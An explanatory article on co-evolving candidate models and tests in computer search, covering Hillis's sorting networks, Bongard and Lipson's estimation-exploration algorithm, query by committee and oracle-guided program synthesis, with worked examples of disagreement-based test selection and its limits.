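# Co-evolution of models and tests as a way to find where models fail

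## What is being co-evolved, and where did the idea come from?

Co-evolution of models and tests is a computer search method in which two processes improve against each other. One generates candidate models, such as programs, equations or classifiers, that give an answer for any input. The other generates tests, which are inputs, questions or experiments to put to those models. A model scores well when it passes the tests, and a test scores well when models fail it or give conflicting answers to it. The method goes back to a 1990 experiment on sorting programs, and researchers have since applied it to robots, equations and language models.

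Co-evolution changes the tests along with the models, so the tests can keep finding the models' faults as those faults change. The usual alternative is a fixed list of tests, which requires whoever writes it to guess in advance where the models will go wrong. Once the models pass every test on the list, it gives no further information, however many faults remain.

Each test also needs a source for its right answer, which computer scientists call an oracle. The oracle may be a program run, a person, another model acting as judge, or the system that the models try to describe. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*, used the last kind. Their hidden system was a small abstract machine that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. The machine would classify any single string, but it could not confirm that a proposed model of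 it was correct. Comparing the model and the machine on a very large sample of strings would come close to confirming this, but that is impractical when each answer is expensive, slow or dangerous to obtain.

### Breeding solutions

The first work of this kind used genetic algorithms on both sides. John Holland developed the genetic algorithm in the 1970s, modelling it on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, each written as a string of symbols, and scores every string with a fitness function. Selection then picks parents, favouring the high scorers. Crossover cuts two parents at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other, and mutation changes an occasional symbol at random. The offspring replace their parents, and the cycle repeats.

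Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* gives a toy example where fitness is the number of 1s in a string of eight bits. The four starting strings are 00000110, 11101110, 00100000 and 00110100, with scores of 2, 6, 1 and 3. The average is 3, so the second string, which scores twice that, is expected to fill two of the four parent slots. Crossing it with the fourth string after the first bit produces 10110100 and 01101110. After a couple of mutations, the new population scores 3, 5, 1 and 5. The best string has disappeared, but the average has risen from 3 to 3.5, and enough repetitions will produce a string of eight 1s.

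The same procedure can search spaces far too large to check every candidate. In *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on co-evolution in computers, Cartlidge (2004) started with random strings of 19 characters and evolved them into the thesis's title. With 53 possible characters, there are more than 10<sup>32</sup> such strings. A population of 100 reached the title in generation 44, after about 4,500 evaluations. But the fitness function counted how many characters matched the title, so Cartlidge had to know the answer before the search began. Few real problems have a score like that. Cartlidge gives the example of tennis ability, which is hard to capture in a formula, although a match will show which of two players is better.

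Reinforcement learning can also improve either side. A system produces an output and receives a numerical reward for it, and a training procedure then adjusts the system's internal settings to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The reward plays the same role as fitness in a genetic algorithm, and it can also depend on how an opponent performs.

Scoring by contest is slightly older than the 1990 experiment. Mitchell describes Robert Axelrod's 1987 work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Axelrod bred strategies for this game, at first scoring each one against eight fixed strategies written by people. Many of the bred strategies scored well above Tit for Tat, the simple copy-your-opponent rule that had won both of his earlier tournaments. They did so by exploiting specific weaknesses in several of the eight,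 so they might not have scored as well against other opponents. Axelrod then had the strategies play one another, so the opponents evolved too. Uncooperative strategies did best for the first 10 to 20 generations, and then strategies that returned cooperation and punished defection began to spread.

In that second experiment the solutions doubled as one another's tests. The next step was to give the tests a population of their own.

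### Sorting networks

Hillis (1990) took that step in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, applying it to the design of sorting networks, a problem people had long worked on. A sorting network is a sequence of exchanges that stays the same whatever numbers are being sorted. Each exchange compares the numbers at two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order.

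Cartlidge gives a network that sorts four numbers in five exchanges. It compares the second and third positions, then the first and fourth, the first and second, the third and fourth, and the second and third again. Given the list 4, 9, 8, 2, it produces 4, 8, 9, 2 after the first exchange and 2, 8, 9, 4 after the second. The third exchange changes nothing, the fourth gives 2, 8, 4, 9, and the fifth gives 2, 4, 8, 9. The network also sorts any other list of four numbers.

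Sorting 16 numbers has repeatedly turned out to take fewer exchanges than people thought necessary. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a general method that needed 65 and conjectured that this was the minimum. Two years later Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, reduced the number to 63, which many people again took to be the minimum. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60.

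A network that correctly sorts every 16-item list of 0s and 1s will sort any list of 16 numbers, so it can be tested on 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, lists instead of the roughly 21 trillion orders in which 16 different numbers can arrive. To see why, suppose that a network fails on some list, leaving a larger number ahead of a smaller one. If we replace the larger number, and everything at least as large, with 1, and everything else with 0, the exchanges move the 0s and 1s along the same routes as before (swapping two equal digits makes no difference). A 1 therefore ends up ahead of a 0, so the network also fails on that list of 0s and 1s.

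### The run without parasites

Hillis searched among short sorting networks for one that worked, rather than among working networks for a short one, because almost any random change to a working network breaks it. A network's fitness was the percentage of test lists it sorted, so partial solutions got partial credit. Running all 65,536 lists on every network in every generation would have been far too slow, so Hillis scored the networks on a random sample.

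Hillis wrote each network as strings containing two copies of its instructions, like the paired chromosomes of an animal. Where the copies specified the same exchange, the network contained it once, and where they differed, it contained both exchanges. A network could therefore have anything from 60 to 120 exchanges, so a run could equal Green's record of 60 but not beat it. The score did not reward short networks, but Mitchell explains that they were favored indirectly. An essential exchange could be lost during crossover unless it appeared in both copies, so matching copies were an advantage, and they also made the network shorter.

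Hillis started every member of the first generation with the same 32 exchanges that open most of the best known 16-input networks. After those exchanges, only 168 of the 65,536 patterns of 0s and 1s can still occur, and 17 of the 168 are already in order. The search was then mostly for the second half of the network, which takes 28 exchanges in Green's version.

Hillis ran the search on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 65,536 processors, using a population of the same size. The networks occupied a grid whose edges wrapped around, and each mated with a nearby partner. In every generation the worse half of the population left no offspring. Runs lasted up to 5,000 generations. Typically one good design, or a few equally good ones, turned up early and spread until each filled its own region of the grid. Crosses between regions produced networks that did not work, and after that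 the population usually stopped improving. The best network had 65 exchanges, matching Bose and Nelson's figure from 1962.

Hillis saw two causes. One was local optima, solutions that every small change makes worse even though better ones exist elsewhere. The other was that the tests hardly distinguished one network from another, because after the first few generations nearly every surviving network could sort most of the random lists. The lists that would have been informative depended on which networks had evolved and could differ from one part of the grid to the next, so nobody could have picked them beforehand.

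### The run with parasites

Hillis's remedy was to add a second population to the same grid. He called its members parasites, and each was a group of 10 to 20 test lists. A network's score now depended on how it handled the parasite at its grid location, and the parasite's score was the number of its lists that the network failed to sort. Parasites evolved by selection, crossover and mutation, as the networks did. The oracle was simple, since a program can check whether a list is in order by reading through it once.

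With parasites the best network had 61 exchanges, four fewer than without them and one more than Green's 60.

Hillis gave two reasons for the gain, which address the two causes of the earlier failure. The first is that parasites help the population escape local optima. When many networks in one region of the grid share the same flawed design, a parasite that exposes the flaw scores well throughout that region, so its offspring multiply and the design loses its advantage. Hillis described "successive waves of epidemic and immunity" that kept the population changing. Runs with a fixed standard of fitness tended to stall after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands.

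The second reason is that testing takes less computation. The parasites that survive are the ones that find faults, so testing each network on 10 to 20 lists is enough. Scoring the whole population then takes roughly a million sorts per generation, while exhaustive testing would take more than four billion.

The experiment proves less than its fame suggests. Hillis reported that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but published only the best network of each kind and no figures on how results varied from run to run. The runs with parasites could also go on for many more generations, so comparing 61 with 65 does not compare runs of equal length. Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but left those results out because the evolving tests had given the most interesting ones. The omitted results would help show whether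 evolved tests beat tests that merely vary. Hillis called the findings preliminary. A few years later, Mitchell thought them a convincing example of what the idea might do, but added that nobody had yet established its usefulness beyond this one case. In later trials on networks for 13 numbers, Cartlidge found that parasites rewarded purely for winning can hold the networks back.

The smallest known sorting network for 16 inputs still has 60 exchanges, and the proven lower bound is 55, according to the table of records in Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*. Mathematicians have proved the minimum size only for networks of up to 12 inputs, according to *Optimal sorting networks*, a problem page last checked in August 2026. So it remains open whether Hillis's network was one exchange larger than the smallest possible or several.

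### Parasites or predators?

Hillis drew on W. D. Hamilton, a biologist who had used simulations and mathematics to argue that co-evolution with parasites can generate genetic diversity in their hosts. The first sorting runs had lacked a diverse population. Hillis mainly called a network a "host" and a group of tests a "parasite", but remarked that "prey" and "predator" would also do, because the two populations evolved at comparable rates. Both pairs of terms have stayed in use. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, list predator and prey as a case of antagonistic co-evolution, and group host and parasite with teacher and learner as cases where the two sides have different roles. The second description arguably suits models and tests better, since a list of numbers is very different from a program that sorts it.

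Both analogies are imperfect because tests that defeat every model do not die out as a result. A predator that catches all its prey starves, and a parasite that kills every host dies with them, but a standard genetic algorithm refills both populations to a fixed size in each generation, as Cartlidge notes.

### Rewarding failure and rewarding disagreement

Hillis's scoring rule became the general pattern. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* says that in all host-parasite algorithms, a solution earns fitness in proportion to the tests it solves, and a test earns fitness in proportion to the solutions that fail it. Researchers have used this pattern for tasks such as planning short round trips and training neural networks to classify things.

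The rule requires the algorithm to have the right answer for every test it scores, including the uninformative tests it will throw away, because it can't otherwise tell whether a model has failed. In sorting, finding the right answer takes almost no computation. If the answers came instead from one-minute trials on a physical robot, scoring a single generation of Hillis's size would take well over a year, even with only 10 tests per parasite.

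Bongard and Lipson wanted to study systems where experiments are expensive, risky or slow, or may change the thing under study. Their estimation-exploration algorithm scores a test by how much the better candidate models disagree about its outcome. For example, two models of a robot may both fit every trial so far, but one predicts that a certain motor command will tip the robot left and the other predicts that it will tip right. At least one model must be wrong, and the algorithm can work that out from the predictions alone. It can compare thousands of possible commands and run real trials only on the most divisive ones.

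The choice between the two rewards therefore depends largely on how hard it is to get right answers. If they are easy to get, as in sorting, a question-asker can be rewarded for making models fail. Otherwise, it can be rewarded for making models disagree, and the oracle has to answer only the winning tests.

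## How does a loop of models and tests work, step by step?

Bongard and Lipson's estimation-exploration algorithm alternates between two searches. The estimation phase evolves models that reproduce every answer the hidden system has given so far, and the exploration phase evolves a test on which the best of those models disagree. The winning test goes to the hidden system, its answer joins the record of past tests and answers, and the next estimation phase works from the longer record. In outline:

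```
SET UP     choose a format for models, tests and answers
           put one random test to the hidden system
           start the record with that test and its answer

ESTIMATE   in each separate subpopulation of models:
             start with random models, plus the subpopulation's
               best model from the last round (if any)
             evolve; fitness = match with all answers in the record
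           pass on the best model from each subpopulation
           if a model is good enough, or the budget is spent:
             go to VALIDATE

EXPLORE    start with random tests
           evolve; fitness = disagreement among the models passed on

TRY        put the fittest test to the hidden system
           add the test and its answer to the record
           go to ESTIMATE

VALIDATE   compare the best model with the hidden system
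             on unseen tests
           if the model fails and budget remains:
             add the new answers to the record, go to ESTIMATE
```

Most of the human judgement goes into the set-up, where someone has to decide what to take as known about the hidden system and how to write models and tests in a form that a program can mutate. The string-classifying machines that Bongard and Lipson studied are an example. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each symbol it reads either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one, and it accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. A machine that accepts strings with at least two 1s, for instance, needs three states: no 1s so far, one 1, and two or more.

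A model can be a small table that lists, for each state, the next state after a 0 and after a 1. A mutation replaces one entry with a random one. A test is a string of 0s and 1s, and a mutation flips a bit or changes the string's length. For selection, the program picks two candidates at random and overwrites the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one. This is simpler than selection in a textbook genetic algorithm, and the program doesn't use crossover.

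The loop uses a lot of computation to reduce the number of trials it needs on the hidden system. In one set of runs, Bongard and Lipson evolved 200 candidates for 50 generations in each phase, so every round went through roughly 10,000 models and 10,000 tests to get a single answer from the hidden system. Each new model must also be run on every past test, so the work per round grows with the number of answers collected, and doubling that number roughly quadruples the total running time.

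### The two scores

For yes-or-no answers, write yes as 1 and no as 0. After *i* answers, Bongard and Lipson score a model as follows:

model fitness = 1 − (|t<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>| + |t<sub>2</sub> − m<sub>2</sub>| + … + |t<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>|) / i

Here t<sub>1</sub> is the hidden system's answer to test 1, m<sub>1</sub> is the model's answer to the same test, and so on. Each mismatch adds 1 to the sum, so the fitness is the share of past answers that the model reproduces, with old and new answers counted equally. When two models score the same, the one with fewer states ranks higher, in the hope that a simpler machine will also be right about untested strings.

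The score for a test uses only the predictions of the *k* models that the estimation phase passed on:

test fitness = 1 − 2 × |0.5 − (c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>k</sub>) / k|

Here c<sub>1</sub> is model 1's prediction for the test. If all the models predict the same thing, the test scores 0, and if they split evenly, it scores 1. With four models, a three-to-one split scores 0.5.

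The same two ideas apply to the many hidden systems that return numbers or curves. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *‘Managed Challenge’ Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification*, tried to recover a pair of equations that describe how two linked quantities change over time. A test was a pair of starting values. For each quantity, a model's error on a test was the largest gap between the predicted and observed curves, and the program averaged these gaps over both quantities and all past tests. Using the largest gap favours models that get sudden spikes right early on. A test's score was the variance of the final values predicted by the ten best models, averaged over the two quantities.

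### An example by hand

Suppose the hidden system accepts a three-bit string if at least two of its bits are 1s. It has rejected 000 and accepted 111, and the estimation phase has produced four models that fit both results.

| String | A: at least two 1s | B: last bit 1 | C: first bit 1 | D: all bits 1 | Test fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (answer known: no) | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 001 | no | yes | no | no | 0.5 |
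| 010 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 011 | yes | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 100 | no | no | yes | no | 0.5 |
| 101 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.5 |
| 110 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 111 (answer known: yes) | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

All four models have a fitness of 1, although only A is right about all eight strings. B and C are right about six, and D about five. Researchers use "subjective fitness" for the score against the current evidence or opponents, and "objective fitness" for the true quality. The algorithm has access only to subjective fitness.

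Strings 110 and 011 tie for the highest test fitness. Suppose the exploration phase returns 110. A and C predict yes, while B and D predict no. The hidden system outputs yes, so A and C keep their fitness of 1, and B and D drop to two thirds. In a real run, better models would replace B and D over the following generations, but here we can just remove them.

A and C differ on only two strings, 011 and 100, so either can be the next test. On 011, A predicts yes and C predicts no. The answer is yes, which removes C. The algorithm has found the rule using four of the eight possible labels, including the two it had at the start.

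The loop would have taken longer with less carefully chosen tests. All four models correctly predict no on 010, so that test would have raised each model's score from two out of two to three out of three and left their ranking unchanged. String 101 would have removed only D, 001 only B and 100 only C, so it would have taken all three tests to remove the models that 110 and 011 removed.

Four labels are enough only because the choice was among these four models. There are 256 ways of assigning yes or no to eight strings, and 16 of them fit the four answers. One of these is the rule "two 1s in a row", which a single mutation can produce from A's three-state machine by making a 0 after the first 1 send the machine back to the start. This rule differs from A only on 101. If it appeared in the next estimation phase, the exploration phase would have one useful test left to find, and a fifth label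 would decide between the two models. The exploration phase can therefore only rule out rivals that the estimation phase has produced.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) applies much the same process of elimination to ordinary computer programs. A language model proposes programs that fit the known examples, and each program starts with a probability based on how plausible the language model rates it. The algorithm then picks the input whose answer should be most informative, gets the correct output from an oracle and drops every program that gives a different output. It repeats these steps until a group of programs that behave alike holds more than half of the remaining probability.

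Chan and Cotterell also prove an upper limit on the number of questions needed. If every answer is sure to rule out at least half of the remaining probability, four equally likely candidates need at most two questions, as in the example, and 1,024 candidates need at most ten. If an answer is sure to rule out only a quarter, the limit for 1,024 candidates rises to 22. The algorithm can still return a wrong program if that program's behaviour fits every answer and started out more probable than the correct program's behaviour.

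### Why the models evolve apart

A genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with near-copies of one good design, as happened across whole regions of Hillis's grid. Near-copies make the same predictions, so every test would score close to 0. Bongard and Lipson therefore divide the models into two subpopulations that never exchange offspring, and each supplies its best model to the exploration phase. This takes no extra computing time, since two groups of 100 models take as long to evaluate as one group of 200.

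With only two models to compare, though, a test can score only 0 or 1. A string that nearly separates the models scores no better than one that comes nowhere near, so the scores can't guide the search towards a test that does separate them. Bongard and Lipson expected more subpopulations to help. In *‘Managed Challenge’*, they used a single population but had each offspring compete only with the parent it most resembled, which lets different designs survive together.

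Either search can also use a method other than evolution. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for equations that describe how quantities change. In each round, a language model picks up to three sets of mathematical operations, such as sines or exponentials, and a separate search program fits one candidate model from each set. The system then looks for the starting conditions from which the candidates' predictions diverge most. If there are fewer than two candidates, it collects no new data that round.

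A badly wrong model can disagree with the others about almost everything, so disagreement alone doesn't make a test useful. The estimation-exploration algorithm therefore counts disagreement only among models that have done well on past tests, to focus new tests on questions the evidence hasn't settled. Abhyankar and colleagues likewise compare only models fitted to the latest data. They score a test by the median distance between pairs of predictions, which would normally limit an outlier's influence. But three models form only three pairs, and an outlier belongs to two of them, so one odd model can still determine which test is chosen.

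*Automating Genetic Network Inference with Minimal Physical Experimentation Using Coevolution* (Bongard and Lipson, 2004) passed only the best model, rather than several, to the exploration phase. The hidden system was a simulated network of genes that raise or lower one another's activity, and each test specified the genes' starting levels. A test scored well if the model predicted that many genes would end between their minimum and maximum levels, because it is harder to infer what is driving a gene that is stuck at either limit. This score needs only one model, but someone must know beforehand what an informative result looks like. Scoring tests by how much several models disagree can remove that requirement.

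### Why the tests start afresh

Each subpopulation of models starts a new round with its best model from the previous round and new random models, because a model that reproduces twenty answers may need only a small change to reproduce the twenty-first. But the exploration phase starts with only random tests. Bongard and Lipson report that this often makes it easier to evolve new tests.

A likely reason is that a test loses its value once the hidden system's answer to it is known. In the example, the fitness of 110 drops from 1 to 0 because the two surviving models both predict yes. Similar tests may have lost their value too, so a population bred from past winners could start with tests that are no longer useful. Starting with new tests is a rule of thumb rather than a requirement, and Bongard and Lipson say in a footnote that keeping some earlier tests might make the algorithm stronger.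 Either way, the answers stay in the record, and every later model is checked against them.

### When a search comes back empty

Sometimes the estimation phase finds no model that fits the whole record. Bongard and Lipson give two explanations. The chosen format or mutations may be unable to produce the right model, or the hidden system may behave inconsistently, for instance by producing different results on the same test.

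Three-bit strings are enough to reproduce the format problem. Suppose each model can read only one bit and outputs yes if that bit is 1. If the correct answer to 110 is yes, the model that reads the last bit is wrong. A yes to 011 rules out the model that reads the first bit, and a yes to 101 rules out the one that reads the middle bit. No models of this kind are left, so further evolution can't help, and the only remedy is to allow a richer kind of model.

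*ALDER* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that proposes equations for physical systems, fits the numbers in them and chooses experiments on which the candidates disagree. The system returns a model only if it passes a separate check. Every model passed when the researchers supplied all the necessary terms and variables. When they deliberately withheld one, every model failed, which revealed a problem that would have stayed hidden if the system always returned its best attempt.

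An imperfect fit can also be temporary, because the latest test result may be too hard for the current models to reproduce. Zykov, Bongard and Lipson (2005) found this in *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification* when they modeled a complex simulated pendulum and always chose the test on which the models disagreed most. This can lead to disengagement, in which all the models do so badly that selection cannot distinguish better ones from worse ones.

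The exploration phase may also find no test that divides the models. Bongard and Lipson list three possible causes: the good models may all be perfect, the search for tests may be failing, or part of the hidden system may be out of reach of any test. Only the first is good news, but the disagreement score is 0 in all three cases. It is also 0 if the models have become copies of one another, in which case Bongard and Lipson suggest looking for tests whose predicted outcomes are unlike any seen in earlier trials.

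A small change to the example shows how tests may be unable to examine part of a system. The rules "at least two 1s" and "two or three 1s" agree on every string of up to three bits and first differ on 1111. If tests are limited to three bits, none can distinguish the two rules.

Chan and Cotterell count two programs as the same if they agree on every input in a large random sample, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on all possible inputs. This leaves some room for error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the language model gave a program a probability of one in 1,000, and the program matches the hidden one on all 1,000 sampled inputs. Then, with 95% confidence, the first program is wrong on no more than about 1% of inputs of the same kind.

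In practice, the limit may be what the experimenters allow. ALDER, designed by Cao and colleagues, excludes experiments that break its safety rules, then scores the rest lower for cost and higher for differing from earlier ones. It returns no model if no safe experiment can distinguish between the remaining candidate models or if the budget runs out.

### Checking the winner

When a model fits the whole record, Bongard and Lipson compare it with the hidden system on unseen tests. The record is a poor sample of the system's behaviour, because the exploration phase picked each test to make a particular set of models disagree, not to be typical. If the model fails, they add the new tests and answers to the record and resume evolution. The next check needs fresh tests, because these are now part of the training material.

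ALDER keeps its checking data out of the loop permanently. The part of the system that proposes equations receives only the broad category of a failure, not the data or the scores. Even so, Cao and colleagues warn that checking repeatedly against the same data may produce models that suit those data in particular. The check inside LLM-ACES is easier to pass because Abhyankar and colleagues take 20 points from each new curve and assign them alternately to training and validation, so nearly every validation point lies between two training points on the same curve.

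### The hidden system as an anchor

Bongard and Lipson call their algorithm a hybrid. In what they call pure co-evolution, a candidate's score depends only on its opponents. For example, one of Axelrod's later Prisoner's Dilemma strategies could score better merely because the others had changed. The estimation-exploration algorithm still uses the models to score tests, but it scores models by how well they match the hidden system. The exploration phase goes through thousands of tests, and a test can affect a model's score only if it has been run on the hidden system.

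Besides using a fixed standard of correctness, the estimation-exploration algorithm keeps every answer permanently. If a mutation makes a model right about 011 but wrong about 110, the model's fitness drops immediately. Hillis's sorting networks also had a fixed standard, but each network faced only the lists in the current parasites. Once a list had dropped out of that population, a network could lose the ability to sort it without losing fitness. Bongard and Lipson argue that keeping every answer prevents cycling, in which candidates repeatedly lose and relearn the same abilities as their opponents change.

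Subjective fitness can still be misleading. It may fall because the tests have become harder, even though the models are improving. It may also stay high after a run of easy tests while the models become less accurate. Bongard and Lipson expect both effects to be temporary. An accurate model will also fit the results of later tests. A model that fits only the existing results will tend to disagree with its rivals, so the next test will target its errors.

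This reasoning assumes that the hidden system stays the same. If a robot lost a leg halfway through a run, the early answers would describe the intact robot, and an accurate model of the damaged robot would lose fitness for failing to reproduce them. The reasoning also assumes that the models' errors differ. Where all the models make the same mistake, they agree, so the exploration phase does not favor tests there.

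## Why should a test seek disagreement, and what does disagreement miss?

When models give different answers to a test, at least one of them must be wrong, while a test they all answer the same way leaves their ranking unchanged. Information theory can measure how much information a given disagreement provides.

Suppose four models fit all the evidence so far, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be that one. If a share *p* of them predicts yes, the answer to the test is worth, on average:

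information in bits = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

A test that splits the four models two-two yields 1 bit, because two models survive whatever the answer is. A three-one split yields 0.81 bits on average. One time in four the odd model out is right, which eliminates the other three and yields 2 bits. The rest of the time it is wrong, and eliminating it yields only 0.42 bits. A test on which all four models agree yields nothing. Bongard and Lipson's disagreement score ranks the three cases in the same order.

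Getting a full bit from each test doesn't always reduce the number of tests needed. If a question-asker starts with all 256 possible rules for three-bit strings, every untested string splits the surviving rules in half, whatever the earlier answers were. Each test yields a full bit, but finding the rule still takes all eight tests, the same as going through the strings in order. Disagreement saves tests only when the models come from a narrower set, in which the answer for one string gives information about others, but narrowing the set can also leave every model wrong about the same string.

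### Query by committee

Choosing tests by disagreement has a history outside evolutionary computing. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models, called a committee, on the same data and then asking for the correct label of an input that half of them classify one way and half the other.

Their simplest illustration is the game of high-low. The hidden system is a number between 0 and 1, and the answer to each guess is whether it is too high or too low. The models that fit the answers are all the numbers between the highest guess that was too low and the lowest that was too high. Guessing the midpoint halves this range every time. After ten guesses the range is 1/1,024 wide, and a model picked at random from it gives the wrong answer on about 0.03% of random guesses. Ten random guesses leave an average error of about 5.6%, and reaching 0.03% takes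 2,046 of them. Most random guesses soon fall outside the range, where all the remaining models agree, so the answers rule none of them out.

In most problems nobody can calculate the midpoint, but a committee drawn at random from the models that fit the data can be used to estimate it. An input that splits the committee evenly probably splits all the surviving models into parts of similar size. Larger committees come closer to exact halving, but two members already do well. In high-low, if a program draws random guesses and keeps only those on which two randomly picked models differ, each guess it keeps yields 0.84 bits on average.

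Seung and colleagues also studied perceptrons, simple classifiers that add up weighted inputs and output yes if the total is positive. At first, choosing inputs on which a committee of two disagreed worked hardly better than choosing them at random, presumably because almost any label is informative when the models have seen few. As labels accumulated, the committee's error fell exponentially, while the error with random inputs fell only in inverse proportion to the number of labels.

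The drawback is the wait for a useful input. By the time the error in high-low is down to 0.03%, two random models differ on only about one guess in 3,000. The estimation-exploration algorithm avoids the wait by evolving a divisive test, but constructed tests can be meaningless. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) describes how Baum and Lang had a program construct images to query while it learned to read handwritten characters. Many of the images were meaningless blends of characters that a person could not recognise.

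### When does it provably save labels?

Freund and colleagues analysed the two-member version. The program draws an input from the usual source and picks two models at random from all those that fit the data. It obtains the correct answer only if the two models disagree, and it stops after enough agreements in a row.

The argument that agreement implies accuracy depends on treating the hidden rule as a random draw from the same pool as the models. Two models are then as likely to differ on a random input as a model is to differ from the hidden rule, so a long run of agreement between models is good evidence that their error is low.

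If every question yields at least some fixed amount of information, the total grows in proportion to the number of questions. But the total information in a stream of random inputs grows only logarithmically, because later inputs are increasingly predictable. The questions can't yield more information than the stream contains, so they must become rarer as the stream goes on, which saves labels. Roughly, cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% takes a hundred times as many inputs but only about twice as many labels.

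The theorem has several conditions:

- The set of possible rules must have limited flexibility, in the sense that it can't produce every possible labelling of arbitrarily many inputs.
- The minimum amount of information per question must hold at every stage.
- The answers must be free of noise.
- The program must be able to pick at random from all the rules that fit, using roughly the right starting probabilities.

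Freund and colleagues proved that perceptrons meet the required minimum of information per question when the inputs and the possible rules are spread fairly evenly and an initial batch of ordinary labels has narrowed the search. For a related geometric problem, they found a minimum of 0.67 bits per question, regardless of the number of dimensions. Random inputs yield less information as the number of dimensions grows.

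An evolved population doesn't meet the last condition, because it is not a random sample of the models that fit. Its members are often related, and selection favours the models that mutations reach most easily. The theorem gives a reason for co-evolution to target disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

Freund and colleagues also give a case in which seeking information alone goes wrong. In a game of high-low with two hidden numbers, each guess concerns one number, and future guesses will be divided equally between the two. A question-asker that keeps halving the range for one number gains a full bit of information every time, but it learns nothing about the other, so its overall error never falls below one in six. Query by committee avoids this problem because its inputs come from the same source as the future ones, so most disagreements concern whichever number is less well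 known. A program that evolves tests purely for the largest split lacks this protection and may use its tests on inputs that rarely occur in practice.

### Letting a solver look for the rival

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) used disagreement to write short programs automatically. One application was to find a readable program that does the same thing as a piece of deliberately scrambled malware. The scrambled program can still be run, so it can serve as the hidden system.

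The method builds programs without loops from a given library of operations, such as addition or a bit-by-bit "and". It uses a constraint solver, software that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none. The solver first finds a program that fits all the known examples. It then searches for a second program that also fits them, along with a distinguishing input, on which the two programs give different outputs. The hidden system supplies the right output for that input, and the new example joins the others. The process repeats until the solver proves that no such second program and input exist.

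For example, suppose the task is to switch off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a string of bits, so that 01011 becomes 01000. Given only that example, the solver might propose (x + 1) & (x − 1), where x is the string read as a binary number and & keeps a 1 only where both sides have one. Since x + 1 is 01100 and x − 1 is 01010, the output is 01000. The program (x + 1) & x also gives 01000. The two programs differ on 00000, where the first gives 00001 and the second gives 00000. The correct output is 00000, which rules out the first program. Five more distinguishing inputs rule out the second program and the other remaining candidates, leaving (((x − 1) | x) + 1) & x, where | means a bit-by-bit "or". In total, the search uses seven of the 32 possible five-bit strings.

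Searching for a rival with a solver is stronger than comparing the members of a population. In Bongard and Lipson's loop, a wrong model can survive because evolution never produced the rival that would expose it. The solver searches every program that the library allows, so if it finds no rival, all the programs that fit the examples behave identically on every input. If the library can express the correct program, the surviving program must be correct.

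When the library lacks a necessary operation, the solver may find that no program fits the examples, which at least reveals the problem. But it may also find exactly one behaviour that fits them and is wrong elsewhere. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) therefore includes a correctness check in its account of the method, but only once a single program remains. It recommends distinguishing inputs for cases where checking a program against its full specification is difficult, and checking only at the end keeps these checks few.

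The guarantee also assumes that the hidden system's outputs are correct and that the solver can finish its search. A solver can realistically finish for short programs built from precisely defined operations, but a robot's possible models and movements are much harder to put into a form that it can search exhaustively. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) makes part of this easier by letting a solver call outside programs for steps that are awkward to express in logic. A request for a distinguishing input is one of several kinds of query that the solver can send, and the reply includes the correct output.

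### Errors that all the models share

The worked example with three-bit strings shows how choosing tests by disagreement can fail. Its hidden rule accepted strings with at least two 1s. Suppose the rule also accepts 010, which all four models rejected. Because the models agree on 010, it always scores 0 and the loop never selects it. The loop therefore runs as before and ends with the model "at least two 1s", which fits every answer collected but is wrong about 010.

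None of Bongard and Lipson's three explanations for finding no divisive test covers this case. The surviving model was not perfect, the search worked, and the hidden system would have produced the revealing output if tested. The models also differed from one another, so checking for copies would not have helped.

A little arithmetic shows how much disagreement can hide. Take two models that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 18% of the questions and are wrong together on 1%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree and are wrong together on 10%. In general:

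disagreement rate = error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2 − 2 × rate of shared errors

The average error of the two models is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, so a high rate proves that at least one model is inaccurate. But the average error could be far higher than this minimum, so a low rate proves that the models are accurate only with a further assumption about how their errors are related.

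Query by committee assumes that the hidden rule is like another member of the committee. Seung and colleagues assume that some model in the set is exactly right, and Freund and colleagues assume that the hidden rule is like another random draw from the pool of models. If the models can't express the hidden rule, or if the method of generating them almost never produces it, the assumption fails, and the committee members may agree with each other far more than they agree with the hidden rule.

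Models can share an error because they use the same format, learn from the same faulty answers or start from the same assumptions about which variables matter. Language models trained on much of the same text may also share misconceptions, so a model that tests programs may miss errors made by the model that wrote them.

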